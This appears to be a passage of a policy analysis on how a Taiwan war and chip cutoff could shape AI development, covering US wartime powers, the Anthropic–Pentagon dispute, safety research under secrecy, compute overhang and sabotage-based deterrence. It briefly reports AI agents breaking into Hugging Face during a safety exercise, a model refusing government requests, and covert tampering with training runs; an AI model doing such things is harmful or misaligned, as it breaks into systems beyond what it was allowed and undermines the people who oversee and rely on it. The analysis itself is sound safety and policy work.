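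Some effects of an export control last after it is lifted. A developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips might not switch back when Nvidia's become available, and an operator that has lost its Chinese customers may fill its data center with others. Companies can also be more cautious than the law requires. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reported that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended certain shipments to Chinese customers after the November rule, but it gave no source or details.

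Unlike naval rehearsals for a blockade, trade controls also tend to come with dates. The tariff truce ends on January 10, the minerals suspension on January 27 and the grace period for foreign data centers on February 17. An AI developer could decide before each date how many chips it would need if the talks failed.

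## Secrecy and government direction of AI companies in a war

Export controls limit what an AI company can sell abroad. In a war, the US government could go further and tell a company whose work to do first, what to keep secret and which employees may see it, without taking ownership of the company. Most of the laws it would need already exist, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the strongest of them against Anthropic.

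### What Washington could order

That law is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president make a company accept a government contract and fill it ahead of other orders. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII covers, among other things, agreements between the government and competing companies.

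Under Title I, an AI developer might have to run military work before its paying customers' work. The president can also allocate materials and facilities, which could mean deciding who gets to use a data center. To control the civilian market in a material, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without badly disrupting civilian supply. That finding would be easy to make about AI chips during a blockade of Taiwan. But Title I excludes employment contracts, so the president can't use it to force a researcher to work on a project.

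It is less clear whether a priority order could change a company's terms of use. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or wants something it doesn't supply. A developer could argue that its usage policy is a regular term, and that a model retrained to refuse less is a new product. The department can override these grounds for rejection, and no court has ruled on how they apply to AI.

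Congress also has to keep renewing the DPA. Most of it lapsed in October and November 2025, and Haynes Boone, a law firm, advised that agencies could not issue new priority contracts until Congress renewed it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill enacted in early September, moved the next expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. On October 22, Trump invoked the DPA's financing powers for oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), an article by lawyers in The Legal 500, says Congress might well pass another short-term spending bill with extensions attached.

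A wartime president would still have options during a lapse. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes an earlier lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, which covered the whole Gulf War. George H. W. Bush kept priority orders going under older laws. One of them, a provision of the Selective Service Act, lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill a military order.

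A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The president can declare a national emergency himself, so the bill would restrain him mainly in peacetime.

Other powers deal with information and people.

| Power | What the government could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Invention secrecy order | Forbid an inventor to disclose an invention | Covers inventions in patent applications |
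| Classification | Restrict information to people with clearances | Covers information the government owns, controls or paid for |
| Export control on model weights | Require a license to send weights abroad | Doesn't cover weights already published |
| Security clearances | Decide who may work on secret projects | Doesn't cover a company's other work |

Patent secrecy orders would cover little, because AI companies mostly keep their training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. Classification has a larger gap, because the government can't classify research that a private company did with its own money. The exception is the nuclear field, where the Atomic Energy Act makes weapons information secret no matter who produces it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI. Without one, the government would impose secrecy mainly through contracts, since a company that accepts classified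 work also accepts the rules for handling it.

BIS could restore its abandoned control on model weights by issuing a new rule. It can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export to that employee's country, so an export rule can restrict who works on a model as well as who buys it.

### The steel seizure and its limits

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6–3, less than eight weeks after the order. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 but decided not to. Justice Robert Jackson wrote the opinion that later courts have relied on most, in which he said that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress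 has opposed it.

A president therefore could not seize an AI company just by citing a war. But the ruling offers much less protection against priority orders or export controls, which Congress has authorized. The First Amendment may protect researchers better. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. The government would face a similar burden if it tried to block a private company's unclassified paper, but the company would have to be willing to fight a government it might depend on for contracts and chips.

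### China's powers

Chinese law gives the state more power over property and people. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the Standing Committee of China's legislature to order a mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened. A conflict over Taiwan would qualify on almost any of these grounds.

Article 54 of China's National Defense Mobilization Law lets governments down to the county level requisition civilian equipment and premises if official reserves run short. Owners must comply, though the law provides for compensation. Article 63 allows special controls on industries that include telecommunications, information networks and energy. The state can also call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defense service, with some exemptions. The government could therefore requisition a Chinese AI developer's data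 center and call up its engineers.

China's government has some powers over AI developers that don't depend on wartime mobilization. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep its secrets. The state secrets law covers science and technology, and the patent law requires a security review before anyone applies for a foreign patent on an invention made in China. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a developer would have little chance of overturning an order.

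DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models with all of these laws in force, so the laws don't by themselves make Chinese AI secretive. But Beijing could use them to end such publication without passing new legislation.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The closest recent test of the U.S. government's power to direct AI companies arose from a Pentagon contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 and gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall it demanded that Anthropic drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

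Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in mass surveillance. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The dispute was therefore less about any planned operation than about who would decide how Claude could be used.

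On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

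Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. He never used the DPA. The Pentagon kept negotiating afterward, telling Anthropic "we are very close here."

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August the California court permanently blocked one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The law behind this designation concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the government had conceded that Anthropic couldn't access its models once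 the Pentagon had installed them.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite conclusion on September 25, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 law it was applying as not requiring bad intent. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that the model might not cooperate in combat. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malice.

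The rulings can coexist because they concern different laws, but the judges also read the same events differently. The California court saw retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The majority in Washington concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon had skipped a required notice, but treated the omission as harmless.

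The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the government since 2018.

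A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that a commander needs to know that software will work when an operation starts. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argued that a company supplying critical AI can't keep control over lawful military uses. Anthropic could answer that its limits were only contractual, that it had no technical means of enforcing them, and that it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

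The interim ruling that may matter most for a war over Taiwan came in April, when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict," in this case the war with Iran. Judges would probably defer to the government at least as much in a war with China.

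National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could now use the 2018 law against other American suppliers whose restrictions obstruct it. But the law only lets the government exclude a supplier, so Anthropic lost business but kept control of its model. Excluding a leading developer would also make less sense in a war that had cut off new chips, because the military would need every capable supplier. The DPA would suit that situation better, but nobody yet knows how far its powers extend.

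### How physicists stopped publishing

Researchers in a field can stop sharing their work openly before a war starts, without being ordered to. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists in several countries raced to publish on it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to withhold anything that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and in April 1939 published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible.

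By the summer of 1940, American physicists had largely stopped publishing research on fission. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had organized a committee that reviewed fission papers sent by journal editors and asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. One was Louis Turner's paper on how uranium might be turned into a new element that could fuel a bomb, which was not published until 1946. The halt began while the United States was at peace, and no law required it.

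Foreign governments could learn something even from a halt in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American fission papers had disappeared from the journals, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program.

The US Army took over the American work that year as the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves ran it on the principle that people should know only what their own jobs required, which created a safety problem. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant didn't know what the material was for and were storing it in amounts that could have started a chain reaction. Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless Feynman could explain the danger. The Army let him, and the engineers changed their designs.

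Political scientists call it securitization when a government starts to treat a technology as a matter of national security, no longer subject to ordinary openness. Fission research went from open publication to military control in a little over three years, and much of the secrecy outlasted the Second World War.

The comparison with commercial AI is weakest on money, because fission had no commercial market in 1940. AI companies have paying customers around the world and investors who expect more customers, so a government that shut down ordinary sales would also remove much of the money for further research. Anyone who uses a public model can learn some of what it can do, and anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can keep a copy regardless of what a government later orders.

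Physicists also had more left to conceal than AI companies do. Leading AI developers already hide most of their training methods from one another, so further secrecy would heavily affect what they still publish, including safety tests and alignment research. A voluntary halt to publication like Breit's would also be harder to arrange. His committee dealt with a small community that mostly feared the same enemy, while AI researchers disagree about whether Chinese competition or AI itself is the greater threat.

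### What secrecy would do to safety work

In a war, AI companies would probably start by publishing fewer test results. An enemy could use a report on whether a model can break into computer networks to learn what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, already lets developers remove details from their published safety documents for national security reasons. The government could still get the results. In 2023, Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs and safety tests to the government, though Donald Trump revoked it in 2025. But customers, rival developers and independent researchers would no longer be able to check a company's claims.

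Outside evaluators would have trouble getting access. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get a clearance for Top Secret work, whereas METR tested Anthropic's monitoring systems in three weeks. An evaluator that had no clearance when a war began might not get one before the model it wanted to test was obsolete. Government testers, such as those at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could take over some of the work, but they would be judging systems that other parts of the government wanted quickly.

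California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But if a model misbehaved on a classified military network, its developer might not be allowed to tell the state or warn competitors that could be training models with the same fault. A classified channel between developers would solve most of this problem, but someone would have to build it and admit the smaller companies.

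Foreign staff could lose access to the models that most need safety work, because the United States normally grants security clearances only to citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. A first degree doesn't establish citizenship, but a rule against Chinese nationals would clearly exclude many people. Governments make exceptions for people they badly want. Enrico Fermi, who ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, had legally been an enemy alien for most of that year.

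Whistleblowers would have fewer ways to report problems. Giving classified information to a reporter can be a crime. An employee could legally complain to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but those officials might know little about AI and have few outside experts to consult. The employee could also lose their security clearance, and therefore their job, and courts rarely question clearance decisions.

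Shared alignment research might survive wartime secrecy better than other shared research. An effective alignment method benefits everyone if it keeps a rival from losing control of its own AI. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union learn about the electronic locks they were putting on nuclear weapons because they wanted Soviet weapons to be secure as well. Sharing is harder with AI because a method that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful to an army. Officials who couldn't separate the safety benefit from the military one would probably withhold the method.

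A war would immediately put pressure on companies' rules about military use. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use," so a company that won't accept those terms already has little chance of new work there. The government's own rules would remain, including a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons systems before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need.

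### The case for state direction

Better security is the most plausible benefit. RAND researchers judged in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers would probably need government help to protect their weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services. Agencies could provide guarded buildings, vetted staff and intelligence about planned thefts. Government protection can fail, as it did when Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed bomb designs from inside Los Alamos. But a company trying to stop a major state from stealing its model without that help is in a worse position.

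The government could also help domestic rivals stop racing. Antitrust law discourages competitors from agreeing to delay their products, but Title VII of the DPA gives them a defense if they act under a government-approved agreement. The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs." Trump made a finding in those words for munitions and their supply chains on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. AI companies could use the same provision for an agreement to test each other's models, or to wait until all of them had fixed a shared flaw.

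A government order to stop training could bind every American developer at once, which no company can do by halting under its own policy. In October 1942 the War Production Board, which directed wartime production, ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more useful work. The owners sought compensation, but in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing. The president could try something similar under Title I of the Defense Production Act by allocating data-center capacity away from training, but would have to justify it as serving national defense.

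In 1942, officials knew what the gold mines were producing and what they wanted instead. Before stopping an AI company, officials would have to learn that its model was dangerous. They would depend on evaluators who had been allowed to test the model and employees who were able to report what they saw.

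## Whether a crisis would give safety work more time or make AI more dangerous

A war over Taiwan would leave AI developers with fewer chips and give governments more reason to control the supply. The shortage could slow AI progress and give safety researchers more time. But frightened governments might also take more risks with AI and stop talking to each other about it. Both effects could happen at once, so the overall result for safety depends on which is larger.

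### What safety researchers would gain from a delay

A two-year cutoff would delay AI by roughly 16 to 18 months, on the estimates given earlier. That falls within the 6 to 24 months that Karnofsky allows his imaginary company Magma, but the delay would be less useful. Magma waits once it is able to build transformative AI, so it can study the model it is worried about. A cutoff could come several years before transformative AI. Researchers would then spend the extra months on weaker models, and what they learned might not apply to stronger ones.

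Algorithms would also keep improving. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, a fixed stock of chips still produces new ideas, but each idea takes more experiments than the last. Suppose the number of chips and the efficiency of algorithms both normally double each year. If the stock of chips stopped growing and β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, were 1 (an invented value), algorithms would become 2.4 times as efficient over two years instead of 4 times.

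Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 16 times today's effective compute, which is two years away on trend. If no new chips arrive for two years and growth then returns to normal, developers reach that point after about 3.4 years. The delay gives a safety team about 1.4 more years, but because developers use fewer chips for longer, the total work done by the world's chips before that point differs by less than 1% from what they would have done in two years on trend.

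So a safety team that kept its share of the chips would gain about 16 months but no extra computing. A team that lost part of its share would do less computing in total, and alignment research would probably lose some of its share early.

Some safety work needs time more than chips. Theorists could use the extra months, and so could people who study how existing models work internally. People who draft laws and standards could too, if legislators still had time for AI during a war. But researchers can't test whether an alignment method still works on a larger model until that model is built.

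### Compute overhang

A compute overhang builds up when algorithms improve while chips are scarce, so that new chips bring a sudden jump in capability. The table extends the same example to a third year, when chips become available again and algorithmic efficiency doubles as before. Effective compute starts at 1.

| End of year | No cutoff | Cutoff, then fabs resume where they left off | Cutoff, then supply catches up at once |
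|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 9.6 | 38 |

If the fabs simply resume, effective compute quadruples in the third year, as in any normal year. It jumps only if the world also gets all the chips it missed, growing 16-fold in one year instead of the usual two.

Even then, effective compute stays below the trend, so an overhang would not bring a dangerous model sooner than it would have arrived in peacetime. The problem is how quickly effective compute would grow during the final jump. A developer that tests its models every three months would normally find that effective compute had grown by about 40% since the last test. During the jump it would have doubled, so a model could go from harmless to dangerous with fewer tests in between.

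Chess provides some evidence that hardware can have unused potential. In 2020, a LessWrong writer called Hippke ran a modern chess program at the speeds of older computers. He estimated that a desktop computer from 1994 could have beaten the world champion, three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did. DeepSeek is a more recent but more ambiguous case, because a shortage of chips may have made the company more efficient but also held it back. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model matched leading competitors with far fewer chips, but that the company later had to delay another model for lack of compute.

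The main objection to the overhang argument is that chip supply rarely recovers all at once. If the fabs are gone, new ones will start slowly, so catching up will take years. New accelerators also need power and buildings. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after a pause and found no clear example. A jump is most plausible if finished chips pile up in Taiwanese warehouses during a short blockade, or if several countries build replacement fabs during a long one and Taiwan's then reopen.

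A government could cause a similar jump without any new chips by pooling existing ones. By Epoch's figures for the end of 2025, a project that took half of the American share of the world's compute would have about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the average for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Making so many scattered data centers work on one model would be hard, so the gain would be smaller at first. But the gain could come in the first year of a war, while total compute was barely growing.

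### How much risk leaders would accept

Whether a government would do this depends on what its leaders think AI is worth. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivalry makes leaders accept more risk of losing control of AI. It was written by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that officials could similarly tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

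Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the Manhattan Project. Some of its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues place this caution after Germany's defeat, but by Compton's own account, he discussed the risk with Oppenheimer in 1942, when the physicists feared that Germany was ahead of them. This suggests that people can be careful even during a war. But the physicists could calculate whether the air would burn, whereas nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system. An official in a hurry could therefore choose whichever estimate allowed the project to continue.

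Donald Trump has expressed both a belief that AI is decisive and a fear of it. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins," as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. (SI, for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in the same appearance he worried that the technology "may be too super" and said that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. In peacetime, a leader's fear of AI can lead to an agreement even if he believes AI is decisive, but in a war he would probably fear the enemy more than AI.

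Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think it is debatable whether Xi believes AI will soon be as capable as people, and they note that China has concentrated on applying AI in areas such as robotics. If Beijing did decide to cut off America's chip supply for fear of falling permanently behind, it would gain most by acting before TSMC's American plants can operate without Taiwan, which they don't expect before 2030.

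### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would have easier ways to stop an American or Chinese AI project than a war over Taiwan, and that the threat of sabotage could keep both sides from racing. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

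Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that builds AI far more capable than people threatens every other country. If it loses control of the AI, they are all in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case, and they have the means because a data center is much easier to attack than to defend. A government that understands this should expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and so should not make one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but that keeping it stable will take work.

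They arrange the possible attacks in order of severity:

1. Spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Secretly tampering with training data, model weights or chips.
3. Openly attacking cooling systems or power plants by computer.
4. Striking data centers or their power plants physically.
5. Attacking or threatening things unrelated to AI.

They expect physical strikes to be unnecessary in most cases. Building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it.

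For the standoff to last, each side has to know how the other will interpret an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments discuss the steps in advance, put large data centers far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish a dangerous training run from an ordinary consumer service. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centers, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses. If all this worked, governments would put off superintelligence without first negotiating a treaty on it, and safety researchers would gain time.

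The 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as promising but warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI without stopping it for good. It adds that if developers became very good at keeping out hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government can see a missile launch, but it can't easily see how close a rival's AI project is to success, or be sure that an attack would stop it.

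Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be least reliable during a war over Taiwan. Deterrence works on a government that still has something to lose, and a country already under missile attack has less reason to spare its enemy's data centers. A chip cutoff would make those data centers more tempting targets, because replacing a destroyed accelerator might take years instead of the months it takes in peacetime. Developers who feared an attack would have good reason to finish quickly, hide their work and keep inspectors out.

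Secret tampering would also make safety work harder. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many attacks. A safety team that saw a model behave strangely would have to work out whether the training had gone wrong or an enemy had interfered. If the team blamed sabotage too readily, it could miss a real alignment failure.

### Strikes on data centers in the Gulf

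Data centers have already come under attack in a war. In March 2026, during the first days of the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks cut power and started fires, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage.

These were cloud data centers with ordinary business customers, and there is no public evidence that Iran was trying to stop anyone from training an AI model, so the strikes are weak evidence for MAIM as a deterrent. They are better evidence about how an attack might happen. Drones reached the buildings within days of the war starting, so physical strikes did not have to wait for subtler methods to fail.

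The largest American data centers are much safer from drones because they are thousands of kilometers from any likely front line. China would have to attack the American mainland to hit them, which would risk nuclear war. American-run sites in Japan or Southeast Asia would be more exposed. In two of the CSIS wargames, missiles hit Japan and Guam. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ. If he holds to that, more chips will be out of range of a regional war, though hackers could still reach them.

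### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

Governments could reduce these dangers by telling each other what they are doing. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a separate channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

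The incident channel lacked basic rules and procedures at first. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House had given no starting date and hadn't said which incidents would count or what each side would have to share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo said each government would need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it.

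Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In a recent case, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished such accidents from deliberate attacks. During a blockade, it would be hard to prove which had happened. If Beijing told Washington that an AI agent had shut down an American power station by mistake, American officials would probably suspect a lie. The channel would be much more useful if both sides had already used it for small incidents and found the messages to be true.

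On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Discussing tests would help safety more directly than the incident channel, because a testing method developed in one country could find the same fault in the other's models.

The agreement that got the most attention came out of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans in any military decision made with AI and not to let AI act alone in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account said AI should stay under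 human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has said how it would check on the other, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

An older, narrower and clearer promise dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has a good chance of lasting through a crisis because neither leader would want to hand that decision to a machine anyway. The wider Shenzhen understanding would be harder to keep, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

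### Whether the talks would last

The US-China AI dialogue is vulnerable to trade disputes because it grew out of trade diplomacy. The first round took place within the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which reported that officials were preparing the next round, set for November 27, within the same framework. If the trade truce collapsed in January, the officials running the AI talks would also be fighting over tariffs.

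But the talks have already withstood a small shock. The American rule on renting chips came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the two leaders still met on warm terms (Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two militaries also held talks on crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. At about that time, China was sending more than 100 ships into the western Pacific and the waters around Taiwan.

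China has suspended talks with the United States during earlier disputes over Taiwan. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, China canceled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on several other subjects, including climate change. The two militaries' regular meetings on safety at sea did not resume until April 2024. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither dispute led to combat, although China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan during its August 2022 drills. Beijing seems to protest by withdrawing from talks that Washington values, so a blockade would probably end the AI dialogue within days.

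The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of a dangerous crisis leading rivals to agree. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

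But the Cuban missile crisis lasted only 13 days and ended without a war. Negotiators had also been working on a test ban since 1958, so they had proposals ready when their leaders wanted an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union could each detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, and the treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to monitor. The Soviet Union also responded to the crisis by building many more long-range missiles.

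A close call over Taiwan could lead the United States and China to agree on limits on AI if it ended quickly and they already had a draft to sign. No such draft has been published, and a training run is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear explosion. A war would be a much worse starting point for an agreement. Even so, limits can outlast the talks that produced them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off approving the SALT II arms treaty, but both sides largely kept to its limits for several years because they had little to gain by breaking them.

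### When each effect would be larger

The effect depends first on how long the cutoff lasts. A three-month quarantine would barely reduce compute, but it could end the AI talks, prompt new secrecy rules and persuade both governments that they needed AI for the next confrontation. Safety work would suffer most of the political damage and gain almost no time. The delay would be substantial only if the cutoff lasted a year or more.

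A long cutoff still wouldn't help much if transformative AI was very close, because developers might be able to finish it with the chips they already had, especially if a government pooled those chips. The delay would help more if the decisive training runs needed chips that hadn't been made yet, as they probably would if transformative AI was about five years away.

Leaders' beliefs about AI affect both the delay and the danger. A government that saw AI as decisive would shorten the delay by giving AI developers first claim on scarce chips and electricity, and it would be more willing to skip tests. A government that saw AI as one useful technology among many would probably leave developers to cope with the shortage.

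| Situation | If leaders see AI as decisive | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of a few months, AI a year away | More dangerous | Slightly more dangerous, because talks stop |
| Cutoff of two years, AI a year away | More dangerous if existing chips are enough | Probably some extra time |
| Cutoff of two years, AI five years away | Could go either way | More time |

A little recklessness would be enough to cancel the benefit of a delay. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 16 more months of safety work would reduce this to 8%. A wartime government that raised the remaining risk by a quarter would bring it back to 10%. Nobody can estimate these numbers that precisely, so in the table's uncertain case, the crisis could easily make AI more dangerous overall.

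The dangerous cases also look more likely than they would have a few years ago, when few leaders thought much about AI. Trump now calls it decisive, and in a crisis he could act on that belief by giving developers orders well before a chip shortage slowed them down.

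## What published safety plans assume about chips, rivals and governments

The best-known safety plans are mainly about how to test, train and control AI models. They leave most questions about war and government to others, but several state which outside conditions they depend on. Some depend on steady growth in compute, and others on a lead over competitors, protection by the American government or an agreement with China. A crisis over Taiwan could remove any of these conditions.

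### Google DeepMind's technical plan

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that such AI will exist by 2030. They focus on people who misuse models and on models that knowingly act against their developer's intentions, and set aside "structural risks," which arise when many people, organizations or AI systems interact and which no single developer could prevent. An arms race between states would be one such risk.

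The plan's link to chip supply is an assumption called approximate continuity. Shah and colleagues don't expect large, sudden jumps in what AI can do as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. Under this assumption, a modest increase in inputs won't turn a harmless model into an extremely dangerous one, though there is no limit on how much can happen in a month. If the assumption holds, a safety team can test its methods on each generation of models, find the flaws, and prepare for the next few generations while leaving more distant dangers for later.

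A chip cutoff would slow the growth of inputs, which is consistent with this assumption. The assumption could fail if chips later returned all at once. A developer that suddenly received a large supply could still work up through models of intermediate size and test each one, so continuity might survive. But that would take time, and a developer that had just lost two years, or was working for a government at war, would be tempted to skip straight to the largest model it could train.

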